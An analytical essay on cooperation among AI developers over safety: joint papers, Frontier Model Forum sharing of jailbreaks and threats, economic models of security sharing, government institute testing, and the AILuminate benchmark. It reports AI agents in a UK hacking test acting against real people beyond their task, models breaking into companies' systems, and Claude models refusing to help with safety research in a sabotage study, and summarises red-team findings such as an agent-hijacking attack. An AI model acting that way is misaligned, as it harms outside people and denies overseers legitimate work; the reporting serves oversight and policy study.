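Affiliations can also hide a connection between rivals. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on a narrow subject leaves traces in its internal activity that researchers can use to identify the subject. The paper lists universities, the Anthropic Fellows Program and MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. It doesn't list Google DeepMind, although its co-author Neel Nanda had signed the chain-of-thought paper as a Google DeepMind employee three months earlier. OpenAI staff also use MATS. In his November 2025 talk, Korbak, by then at OpenAI, mentioned a project led by his MATS scholar.

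### Why publish without an agreement?

Once a company publishes a result, every rival can read it, even without an agreement to cooperate. If publication raises the spillover rate β from 0.2 to 0.8 and each firm still sets its own budget, the earlier two-firm models predict that cost-cutting research will fall by a third, as before. But they predict that research on preventing industry-wide accidents will rise by half, from 1.2 to 1.8 in units of V/γ, because it is proportional to 1 + β.

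A firm that fears its rivals' accidents would publish its safety research even if those rivals gave nothing in return. This could explain why developers release so much safety research on their own, and it means that a joint paper gives rivals little they wouldn't have learned anyway. A joint paper can still avoid duplicated effort, or persuade readers who wouldn't trust a single company.

These papers don't test the main part of the spillover prediction, because the authors' employers each paid their own staff and nothing suggests that the employers agreed on how much to spend.

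### Company strategy or old colleagues

Both joint papers that openly include researchers from rival developers carry a note that they don't necessarily represent the authors' institutions. The press paid little attention to the first note. VentureBeat reported that scientists from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta had "abandoned their fierce corporate rivalry", and said that more than 40 researchers worked at these companies. Only 23 of the 41 authors did. The companies therefore got credit for cooperation that had required very little of them, as the signalling explanation predicts.

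Still, a government institute and an outside testing group would be unlikely to organise a corporate publicity campaign. Bowen Baker, the senior author from OpenAI, told TechCrunch (2025) that he saw the paper as a way "to get more research and attention on this topic". His comment may be partly aimed at regulators, but it sounds more like an appeal to other researchers.

The researchers' careers explain at least as much. Vlad Mikulik, the senior author from Anthropic, also appears on a Google DeepMind safety report from April 2025, together with nine of the 11 Google DeepMind researchers who signed the chain-of-thought paper, so he was cooperating with a rival's staff whom he had worked with before. Korbak organised a paper with OpenAI's researchers first and became their colleague afterwards. TechCrunch also reports that Meta was offering millions of dollars to researchers at OpenAI, Google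 DeepMind and Anthropic, so competition between developers also spreads former colleagues across the industry.

The December 2026 paper appeared after Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in 2025 and after the second exchange of tests had fallen through. If company strategy were the main cause of joint papers, one would expect them to stop when relations between the companies worsened. One paper with a single author from each company is weak evidence, but it suggests that personal ties can survive a commercial dispute.

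The companies' consent still matters. The chain-of-thought paper was signed by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, as well as by Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. People that senior don't sign a paper about their own companies' products in a purely private capacity. Most plausibly, researchers start these projects because they know each other and share a worry, and their employers let them go ahead when the work reveals little to competitors.

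### Are developers publishing less?

Delaney and colleagues say companies may hold back safety research because of the effort of writing a paper, commercial secrecy, national security and the danger of helping attackers. They think this last danger makes work on robustness especially likely to stay private.

Developers do publish some safety research. OpenAI published the o3 experiment on its alignment blog in July 2026. On Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes how AI agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and excessive flattery. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A rival could use such methods to improve its products, so publishing them counts against a strict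 version of the rivalry prediction. But training the model the agents worked on took only about half an hour on one chip, so the results probably reveal little about how Anthropic trains Claude.

A company can publish more safety papers while sharing a smaller proportion of its safety research. If it publishes twice as many papers but does five times as much research, the share that reaches its rivals falls by 60 percent. Outsiders can't tell from the number of papers whether this has happened, because only the company knows how much it has left unpublished.

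## Sharing information on threats and misuse

Some safety findings are too dangerous to publish. Publishing a working jailbreak, for example, would help attackers as much as it helped other developers. In March 2025 the FMF's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed an agreement to exchange such findings privately.

### What the members share

The agreement is voluntary. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

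- *Vulnerabilities* are flaws that let someone bypass a model's safeguards or corrupt its training data. Jailbreaks belong here.
- *Threats* are attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including who is behind them and how they work.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

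A developer loses little by sharing a jailbreak, because a rival learns almost nothing from it about how to build a better model. It loses more by sharing news of a dangerous capability, which can reveal how far ahead the developer is, as in Ding's model. Members would therefore probably exchange many jailbreaks and few findings about capabilities.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers to settle the scope and legal protections of information sharing. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) limits members to using what they receive for nine purposes, including detecting threats, testing models and strengthening defences. A member may create training data from a rival's warning, but only to fix known safety gaps. Rivals can't inspect each other's training, so they largely have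 to trust each other to comply. The FMF also says it has built legal and technical systems that keep the exchange confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, but it has not publicly explained how they work.

Before the agreement, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) tried out briefings on work that members were publishing anyway, such as Anthropic's research on jailbreaks and OpenAI's reports on misuse. The FMF's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The FMF had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends. The report says that members have shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, but it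 gives no example of a shared finding about capabilities.

The FMF also hasn't published how many items members exchanged, who supplied them or how many flaws they fixed as a result. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) called the agreement's implementation and use "unclear", and the FMF's later updates have clarified only a little. Keeping the jailbreaks themselves secret is sensible, but a yearly count would hardly help an attacker. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether all six companies contribute or one supplies most of the information while the others only receive it. They therefore can't test the free-riding prediction here. They also can't rule out the signalling explanation, because an announcement without figures is an easy way to look responsible.

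### Keeping sharing separate from reporting

People often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. In its May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes *information sharing* as a continuing exchange, usually voluntary, that helps everyone prevent harm. *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to an authority after a particular event, usually because the law requires it. *Incident response* is the urgent work of containing the damage, and the developer concerned does most of it. A company that finds a jailbreak in its own tests might share it. If criminals then use that jailbreak in a serious attack, the company would have to respond and might also have to report the attack.

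The Frontier Model Forum argues that a company will share less if doing so can trigger a legal duty to report. It prefers that companies discuss near misses and early warning signs through voluntary channels, and that governments define reportable incidents narrowly. In slides for a US government workshop that month, it added that it takes no part in mandatory reporting.

This argument is reasonable, because a company that expects a regulator to read its warnings will have its lawyers edit them first. But it also suits the FMF's members, because regulators don't see what the members discuss only with each other. A near miss can matter to the public even if nobody was hurt, and a private channel among six companies gives the public no way to learn of it.

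### A common scale for jailbreaks

Members who exchange jailbreaks need to know which ones to fix first. Some jailbreaks only get a model to repeat what any search engine would find, while others could give an attacker real help. In November 2026 the FMF released a method for rating those that concern cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* names four scoring categories:

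- capability gain
- capability scope
- ease of deployment
- ease of discovery

The first two concern what the jailbreak unlocks, and the others concern how easily people could find and use it. The categories closely match the four in a draft scale that Anthropic had developed with partners and published in July.

So a method that one company started became, at least in outline, a standard that its rivals support. Cooperation was easy here because a scale becomes more useful as more companies adopt it, and adopting it reveals no product secrets. But developers will be tempted to give low scores to jailbreaks of their own models. Whether different assessors reach similar ratings will matter more than the choice of categories, and the FMF plans to test this. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

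The launch also had a public-relations side. Executives from five of the six members praised the framework in the announcement, and three of them work in policy or public affairs. Still, a scoring method for jailbreaks is unlikely to impress voters, and security teams have an obvious use for it.

### How older industries share threats

Other industries have exchanged security warnings for much longer, through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs). The US government began to encourage them in 1998, and banks and other financial firms opened theirs in 1999. A bank that spots a new fraud or piece of malicious software can report it to the center. Analysts there check the report, remove the bank's name if it wants to stay anonymous, and warn the other members so they can block the same attack. Technology companies followed in January 2001, when 19 of them announced the IT-ISAC.

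Firms have had good reason to hesitate before reporting security flaws. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two cases involving CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting internet security problems. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services broke off relations with CERT, accusing it of passing the firm's reports of flaws to third parties, including potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents and posted details of a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

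A member can also join just to receive other firms' warnings. Economists have built two models of security sharing that differ on how serious this problem is.

### When sharing replaces spending

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, consider two firms that each spend money to make a breach less likely. In the simplest version, a rival's shared knowledge is a perfect substitute for a firm's own spending. Let X be what a firm would spend alone, and s₂ the share of its security knowledge that firm 2 passes on. Firm 1 then spends

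x₁ = X − s₂x₂

If both firms are alike and each shares a fraction s of what it learns, each spends X/(1 + s). Suppose X is $9 million and s is one half. Each firm then spends $6 million, two-thirds of what it spent before, and gets another $3 million worth of protection from its partner, so both are as safe as before.

In a more general version, Gordon and colleagues assume only that a rival's information never makes a firm's own spending *more* worthwhile. Sharing still can't raise spending, but security can now go up or down. In one of their examples, the chance of a breach is

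1 / [(x + 1)(y + 1)]

where x is the firm's own spending and y is the part of its partner's spending that it benefits from. If a breach would cost 100, a firm on its own spends 9 and faces a 10 percent chance of a breach. If it receives y = 3, it cuts its spending to 4 and the chance falls to 5 percent. With a different formula, sharing makes a breach slightly more likely, raising the chance from 0.185 to 0.194 percent, because the firm cuts its own spending so far. The firm is better off in both examples.

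But each firm has an incentive to stop sharing. In the example where each firm spends $6 million, suppose firm 1 openly stops. Firm 2 now gets no help, so it goes back to spending $9 million. Firm 1 still receives half of what firm 2 learns, worth $4.5 million, so it needs to spend only $4.5 million itself. It gains by withholding information because firm 2 has to spend more. But firm 2 has no reason to go on sharing either, and once it stops, both are back at $9 million. Gordon and colleagues show that firms share nothing if they can choose freely how much to share.

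The more members a group has, the more each is tempted to contribute little. In the same simple model with N identical firms, each spends X/[1 + (N − 1)s]. If members share half of what they learn, that is about $2.6 million each with six members and about $18,000 each with 1,000. A firm that spends only $18,000 on security will have few discoveries of its own to report. The financial center has thousands of members, so one that reports nothing is easy to overlook. Six AI developers should find it much easier to notice who never contributes, provided the FMF tells them where each item came from.

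Gordon and colleagues propose that the association charge each member for the losses its partners suffer from breaches, and pay it a fixed sum in return. Each firm would then care about its partners' safety as much as its own. But the association would have to know what each breach cost and what each member would lose under the best arrangement, and companies would be reluctant to reveal this information. The FMF has announced no such scheme.

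### When sharing encourages spending

Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by adding customers. Two firms sell similar products and compete on price. Each first decides how much to spend on security (t) and how much of its security information to share (s). Demand for firm 1's product then changes by

t₁ − mt₂ + dt₂s₂ − g

Firm 1's spending attracts customers, and firm 2's spending draws some of them away, to a degree set by m. But if firm 2 shares what it learns, firm 1's customers also feel safer, and d measures how much this raises demand. The last term, g, is the business firm 1 loses if news of its breaches leaks out of the exchange.

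In this model, a firm shares information to soften price competition. Firm 1's information directly helps only firm 2, but the stronger demand lets firm 2 charge more, and firm 1 can then raise its own price without losing so many customers. If the two products were unrelated, firm 1 would have no reason to share. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore find that closer competitors share *more*, the opposite of the rivalry prediction. Customers get better security but pay higher prices.

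Sharing and spending can then reinforce each other. If one firm does more of either, the other responds by doing more of both, as long as d is positive and m isn't too large. It is enough that

m ≤ ds + b₂/2b₁

where s is the lower of the two firms' sharing levels and b₂/b₁ measures how closely their products compete, from 0 to 1. With d = 0.5, s = 0.4 and b₂/b₁ = 0.6, the result holds for any m up to 0.5. If d is negative, so that sharing drives customers away, neither firm shares anything.

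Gal-Or and Ghose note that this effect on demand is the main reason their result differs from that of Gordon and colleagues. In the earlier model, a rival's information only saves money, whereas in theirs it also brings in business.

### Which model fits AI developers?

Sharing can win customers only if they know about it. The FMF's exchange is confidential, and hardly anyone choosing a chatbot will have heard of it. Large companies and governments may pay more attention. Gal-Or and Ghose had such buyers in mind, since the IT-ISAC's members sold security products to firms like Citibank and Lockheed Martin. But even a careful buyer can see only that a developer belongs to the FMF, not how much it shares. A member that shares nothing can reassure customers as much as one that shares a lot, so d is probably close to zero.

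The model of Gordon and colleagues seems to fit the work of finding weaknesses better than the work of fixing them. If a rival shares a thousand jailbreaks, a developer can pay for less testing of its own. But each new jailbreak may give the developer's engineers something else to repair, so shared information can make their time more valuable, an effect the model rules out by assumption. Sharing could therefore reduce spending on finding flaws and increase spending on repairing them.

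Gordon and colleagues' conclusion that firms will share nothing is also too pessimistic for AI. It assumes that a breach at one firm does no harm to the other, but a disaster involving one developer's model could lead to strict rules for all of them. That threat works a little like the charge Gordon and colleagues propose, because it gives companies a reason to warn each other about severe dangers, though not about minor flaws that embarrass only one of them. The FMF's agreement has the same narrow scope.

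Figures for each member's security spending before and after March 2025 would help decide between the two models, but the companies don't publish them. The FMF says the exchange has led to concrete security improvements at member firms. That fits both models, because security can improve even while spending falls.

### Catching companies that copy models

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the FMF about *adversarial distillation*, which is distillation by mass querying that breaks the developer's terms of service.

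The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Public testimony by the FMF's executive director is consistent with it but does not confirm it. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a US House subcommittee in June that distillation copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, so anyone who obtains the copy can misuse it. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and said that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. His request suggests that companies want to share evidence of distillation.

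Developers have stronger private reasons to cooperate against model copying than against any other threat. If someone copies OpenAI's model and sells the copy cheaply, Anthropic and Google lose customers too, so each developer gains when a rival blocks the copier. A developer usually doesn't gain when a rival fixes a flaw in its product, and most of the harm from biological misuse would fall on the public. Pooling evidence also makes copying easier to detect. A copier could spread its questions over three developers so that its traffic looks ordinary to each of them, and only comparing their records would expose it. A rival would learn very little about how to build a better model from a list of suspicious accounts.

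This case refines the rivalry prediction, because copying threatens the companies' core business but isn't something they compete over with each other. The cooperation also gives little support to the signalling explanation, since the news came from unnamed sources rather than a press release, although warnings about Chinese copying are well received in Washington.

The companies' interests only partly overlap with the public's. A copied model without safeguards is dangerous, but a cheap copy also saves customers money. An information exchange that helps the largest developers shut out low-priced competitors could benefit those developers even if it did nothing for safety.

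### Who else could join?

A jailbreak may also work on models from companies outside the FMF, but those companies don't get its members' warnings. In February 2026 the FMF said it would try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and named no company. Its members have reason to protect outsiders whose accidents could hurt the whole industry, but less reason to share evidence of copying with companies that might be doing it.

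President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a broader channel, an AI-ISAC that the Department of Homeland Security would set up with CAISI and the White House's cyber office. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than an industry. AI developers could use it to warn each other and the government, which could then alert hospitals, power companies and others.

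Progress has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said a draft plan was circulating among the agencies but had no timetable. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes the official description of its status as an "ongoing policy dialogue". Andersen wanted to get the design right so that industry wouldn't feel it needed to build a parallel group later.

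The White House then set up a group of its own, announced in July. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), leading AI developers and providers of essential services will use it to tell each other about software vulnerabilities that advanced AI has found. The group includes developers of open models, though the White House didn't name the companies. Trump's order gave the job to the Treasury, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the National Cyber Director, and the article doesn't mention CISA. In November, Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that CISA was also missing from public discussion of the president's new AI task force. The AI-ISAC still shows no sign of opening.

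Existing organisations haven't pressed for a new center either. The IT-ISAC answered the proposal with an article titled *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. Meserole likewise advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, because trust takes time to build. The IT-ISAC and Meserole's organisation both run channels that a new center might displace, but the point about trust is sound, as the quarrel over CERT suggests.

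In August 2026 a much larger group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*). The chipmaker NVIDIA leads the alliance, which has over 120 member organisations. Companies would report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. Experts would look for the causes without assigning blame, and the exchange could publish tests and advice for everyone. Under the draft principles, no single vendor could control the findings.

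Near misses could be the most valuable information that companies share. When an AI agent tries to break into a system and fails, the attempt makes no headlines and may reveal no faulty code to repair. Other companies that run similar agents would still want to know what it tried, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both attacked real targets during recent tests.

When the alliance announced the exchange, it was only a proposal, with draft principles and an open call for ideas. The 120 names are therefore weak evidence about the membership prediction, because supporting a proposal takes almost no effort. Getting companies to describe their own failures to so many others will be harder. If the exchange publishes its lessons, a company can benefit from them without reporting anything, and judging by the numbers from the earlier model, that temptation probably grows strong in a large group.

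## Government AI institutes as intermediaries

In an information exchange, each developer decides which of its own failures to report. A government institute can instead test every developer's models and warn the other developers about any failures it finds. Britain and the United States founded such institutes in 2023.

### What a go-between can do

Two rivals may each know something about safety that would help the other. Neither can tell what the other's knowledge is worth without seeing it, and a company that has seen it no longer needs to give anything in return. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem for trade in information generally.

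Let B be what a company gains from its rival's finding, and L what it loses by revealing its own. If both reveal, each gets B − L. If only one reveals, it loses L and the other gets B. If neither does, both get 0. If B is larger than L, this is the prisoner's dilemma from the exchange of tests, and the threshold (T − R)/(T − P) becomes L/B. With B = 10 and L = 6, a company shares only if it values the next round at 60 percent or more of the present one.

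A trusted third party can hold each company's finding until both have arrived, so that neither company can take without giving. It can also remove trade secrets. For example, it might tell a developer that a certain kind of prompt gets past filters like its own, without explaining how the other company's filter works. Removing those details also makes the finding less useful. If the benefit falls to 4 and the loss to 1, each company nets 3, compared with 4 from a successful direct exchange, but it no longer has to trust its rival. In the two-firm model, the third party raises the spillover rate for safety findings and keeps it low for everything else.

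A hub also reduces the number of agreements needed. Six firms that all deal with each other directly need 15 agreements (N(N − 1)/2 for N firms), but only six if they all go through one hub. A second hub removes most of this advantage. If the six developers each sign with both the British and the American institute, and the institutes sign with each other, there are 13 agreements in total.

The more important advantage is that an institute doesn't sell models, so a developer can let it test an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic were unwilling to give each other that access in 2025 or 2026.

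### From joint tests to repairs

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency in the Commerce Department. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026, it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Safety Institute, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

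In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes had access for a limited time and looked at biology, hacking and software development. o1 solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking exercises, compared with 35 percent for the best earlier model. In the American trials, publicly available jailbreaks got past Claude's built-in safeguards in most cases.

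The institutes published both sets of results, so every rival could read them. But rivals could do little with them, because the jailbreaks were already public and a developer can't learn how to make its own model safer from another model's score on a hacking test.

The work went deeper in 2025, when CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security flaws. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could have controlled the computers it was using and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

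The British testers attacked the biological misuse safeguards of the same product and of GPT-5. OpenAI gave them versions with the safeguards removed and let them read the reasoning of its safety monitor, which no competitor could expect to see. The testers reported more than a dozen weaknesses. OpenAI described this work publicly in September 2025, so other developers could learn that two flaws that look minor may add up to a serious one, but they would still have had to find the equivalent flaws in their own products.

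In the UK institute's alignment case study, Souly and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants at an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. The testers built their method on Anthropic's Petri and then published it. In this case a technique did pass from a developer to a government and then to the public, but Anthropic had already made Petri freely available.

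In 2026 the UK institute has been the more visible of the two. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may also have found some, because developers choose what to report and some of CAISI's work is classified.

The AI Security Institute also compares models across companies. It found that recent open models, which anyone can download, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders can use the gap to judge how long they have before an ability becomes freely available. But in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leading developer that learns its rivals are close behind takes fewer precautions, so even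 a neutral measurement could do some harm.

### Who takes part, and on what terms

Five developers had agreements with CAISI by May 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 and have since renegotiated, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. xAI isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own channel, so CAISI reaches a developer that the Forum doesn't. Amazon and Meta belong to the Forum but weren't among the five.

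NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* sets out the terms of CAISI's agreements with AI developers. CAISI may test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. Any resulting product improvements are voluntary. At publication, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

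In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that added a second track, based on a classified test of hacking ability. The government asks developers whose models score above a secret threshold for up to 30 days of access before the first outside partners get the models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes.

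*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration finished the details of the tests in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had broken into other companies' systems. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the White House still hadn't published the framework as of 10 September.

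Secrecy of this kind makes it safer for a developer to confide in the institute, because the developer can be fairly sure that a classified result won't reach its competitors. It also makes the institute less useful as an intermediary, because the general lesson from that result may not reach them either.

Britain's arrangements are voluntary too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release, but note that it can't compel any company to share a model and that its access has been under threat. Nearly all the developers it depends on are American, so another US order like the one that made Anthropic block foreign nationals in June 2026 could shut out British testers even if the company wanted to admit them.

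### The Alignment Project

The UK institute also runs a research fund, the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, philanthropies and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, by which time the fund had reached £27 million.

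OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million). At that exchange rate, the whole fund totals about $36 million, three times the size of the older AI Safety Fund. OpenAI's gift was at least two and a half times the founding companies' average contribution to the AI Safety Fund.

A company that wanted to free-ride would have stayed out, since others had already paid and anyone may use the research the fund supports. OpenAI joined anyway, which is some evidence against the free-riding prediction, but not strong evidence, because its $7.5 million contribution equaled roughly two hours of the company's total costs in 2025.

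The signalling explanation fits the timing well. The British government announced the new backers during an international AI summit in India, and the founders of the AI Safety Fund had similarly launched it just before the Bletchley Park summit. OpenAI could also be publicly credited with a specific sum, whereas the older fund has never disclosed how much each contributor gave. If companies give more when the public can see each contribution, publishing the amounts would be an easy way to make any joint fund larger.

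Alignment research is closer to the companies' products than tests for bioweapons are, because customers want systems that follow instructions. Under a strict version of the rivalry prediction, it should therefore have received less money. But as with the AI Safety Fund, the backers can keep their own methods private.

### Small budgets and political masters

Transformer puts CAISI's budget this year at about $15 million, of which $5 million is half of a two-year loan. Anthropic spends $15 million on research about every seven hours, based on R&D World's figure for the first half of 2026. The UK institute has almost six times CAISI's budget and more than three times its staff. ABC News excludes the loan and puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, an eighth of the UK institute's. Both comparisons imply that the UK institute's budget is between $80 million and $90 million a year.

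Money may be the easier problem to fix. A bill in Congress would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law, and another draft would authorise $100 million.

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

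In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026, citing The Information). Cairncross lost his post the following month (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House cyber director Sean Cairncross in major shakeup*, 2026). Supporters think being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money, while critics fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

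The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable in June, and CAISI appears to have tested the model only days earlier. According to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the decision, but a developer that hands over a model early may now wonder whether it is helping the same department take the product off the market. An intermediary has to convince companies that it won't use what they show it against them, which is hard for a government that also has regulatory powers. SAFA, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, could take on some of the standard-setting and leave classified tests to CAISI.

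Concentrating dangerous tests in one place also creates risks. In August 2026 the UK institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It resumed most of its work around the start of October. If developers had come to rely on the institute for these tests, a pause like this would leave all of them without a check at once.

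### When a test looks like an endorsement

A company can advertise that a government tested its model, and customers may take this to mean that the government approved it. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in July 2026, partly because OpenAI works with a variety of outside testers. Giving credit for this is reasonable, since outside testing is better than none, but it means a developer can earn credit for agreeing to a test regardless of the result.

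A clean result is also limited evidence that a model is safe. A model that misbehaves in 3 percent of cases has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 independent trials without a fault, and millions of people will then use it. Because access is voluntary, an institute that embarrasses a developer in public may not see its next model. This gives the institute a reason to word its reports gently, even if nobody asks it to.

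### Does the knowledge reach other developers?

The clearest benefits so far have gone to the company being tested. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent, and the government learned what the model could do. NIST's announcement describes both benefits but doesn't mention passing lessons from one developer to another.

CAISI has since stopped publishing reports on its model reviews. In June 2026 administration officials told it to stop while they put the executive order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a letter questioning the reported instruction, and members of Congress were still asking about it in August. ABC News reported in November that publication hadn't resumed. CAISI may still warn developers privately, but there is no public sign that it does.

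The UK's AI Security Institute comes closer to the go-between described in the theory. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes turning three years of testing into shared technical practices, which the institute would develop with the companies and which could later become formal standards. The institute doesn't want to make these practices compulsory. The plan would pass on general lessons without revealing whose model they came from, but it dates only from October and there are no results to judge yet.

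The institutes could test whether lessons from one developer's model help other developers. Suppose the UK institute discovers an attack on one developer's model and tells the others about the general method. If the warning helps, their next models should become resistant to that attack sooner than to similar attacks the institute hasn't mentioned. The institute tests several companies' models, so it could make this comparison. However, some developers would probably have found the weakness on their own, and the institute couldn't ethically delay a warning about a serious flaw to create a control group.

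A simpler step would be to publish aggregate figures each year on how many flaws the testers found, how many affected more than one developer, and how long the first and second developers took to fix the shared flaws. These figures needn't name a company or describe an attack. If the second developer usually took as long as the first, the institute probably wasn't passing on what it learned.

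## MLCommons, a safety benchmark consortium open to any organisation

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, publishes safety grades for named models, and anyone may help design the test. Government institutes, by contrast, test the models that developers give them and publish only part of their findings.

The consortium grew out of a group that began measuring the speed of AI systems in 2018, and most of its benchmarks still measure speed. It has more than 125 members. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a board that balances academia, small companies and large ones. MLCommons' *Get Involved* page lists annual fees of $90,000 for companies with at least 500 employees and $18,000 for those with 10 to 499, plus a joining fee of the same amount. Academics pay nothing. Companies on US trade-restriction lists may join but can work only on open projects. The safety working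 group doesn't require membership, whereas the FMF admits only companies that build frontier models.

Volunteers led the eight teams that built the safety benchmark. The whole group decided by consensus on design questions such as which hazards to test, while MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. Consensus lets a participant hold out against a rule it dislikes, which pushes a group towards standards that everyone can accept. Ghosh and colleagues describe their standards as a baseline and expect some developers to be stricter.

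### What the benchmark tests

MLCommons released the benchmark, AILuminate, in December 2024. It covers 12 kinds of harmful answer from a general-purpose chatbot:

- *Physical harm*: violent crime, sex crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
- *Other harm*: nonviolent crime, hate, defamation, breaches of privacy and breaches of intellectual property.
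- *Harm that depends on the setting*: sexual content, and advice on health, law, money or elections.

A chatbot may describe a crime but must not encourage or help with one. It may give medical advice if it warns that the advice could be unreliable. Graders check for the warning, not whether the advice is right.

Three paid suppliers wrote 24,000 English prompts. MLCommons split them at random into a practice set and an official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some prompts are direct requests for help, and others use a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and holds more prompts in reserve in case developers' models start to fit the current ones too closely.

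Several AI models judge the answers together, so that no single developer's model decides the result. MLCommons trained some of them on answers labelled by human raters. It keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their votes, because a developer that knew both could filter its chatbot's answers through the same models and get a perfect score without the chatbot being perfectly safe.

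### From 12,000 answers to one grade

A system's score S is the percentage of its answers that the judges mark as violating the standard. MLCommons then divides S by the score of a reference:

S* = S(system) / S(reference)

The reference comes from small models with openly available weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). MLCommons finds the two that do best on the benchmark and uses the worse of their scores.

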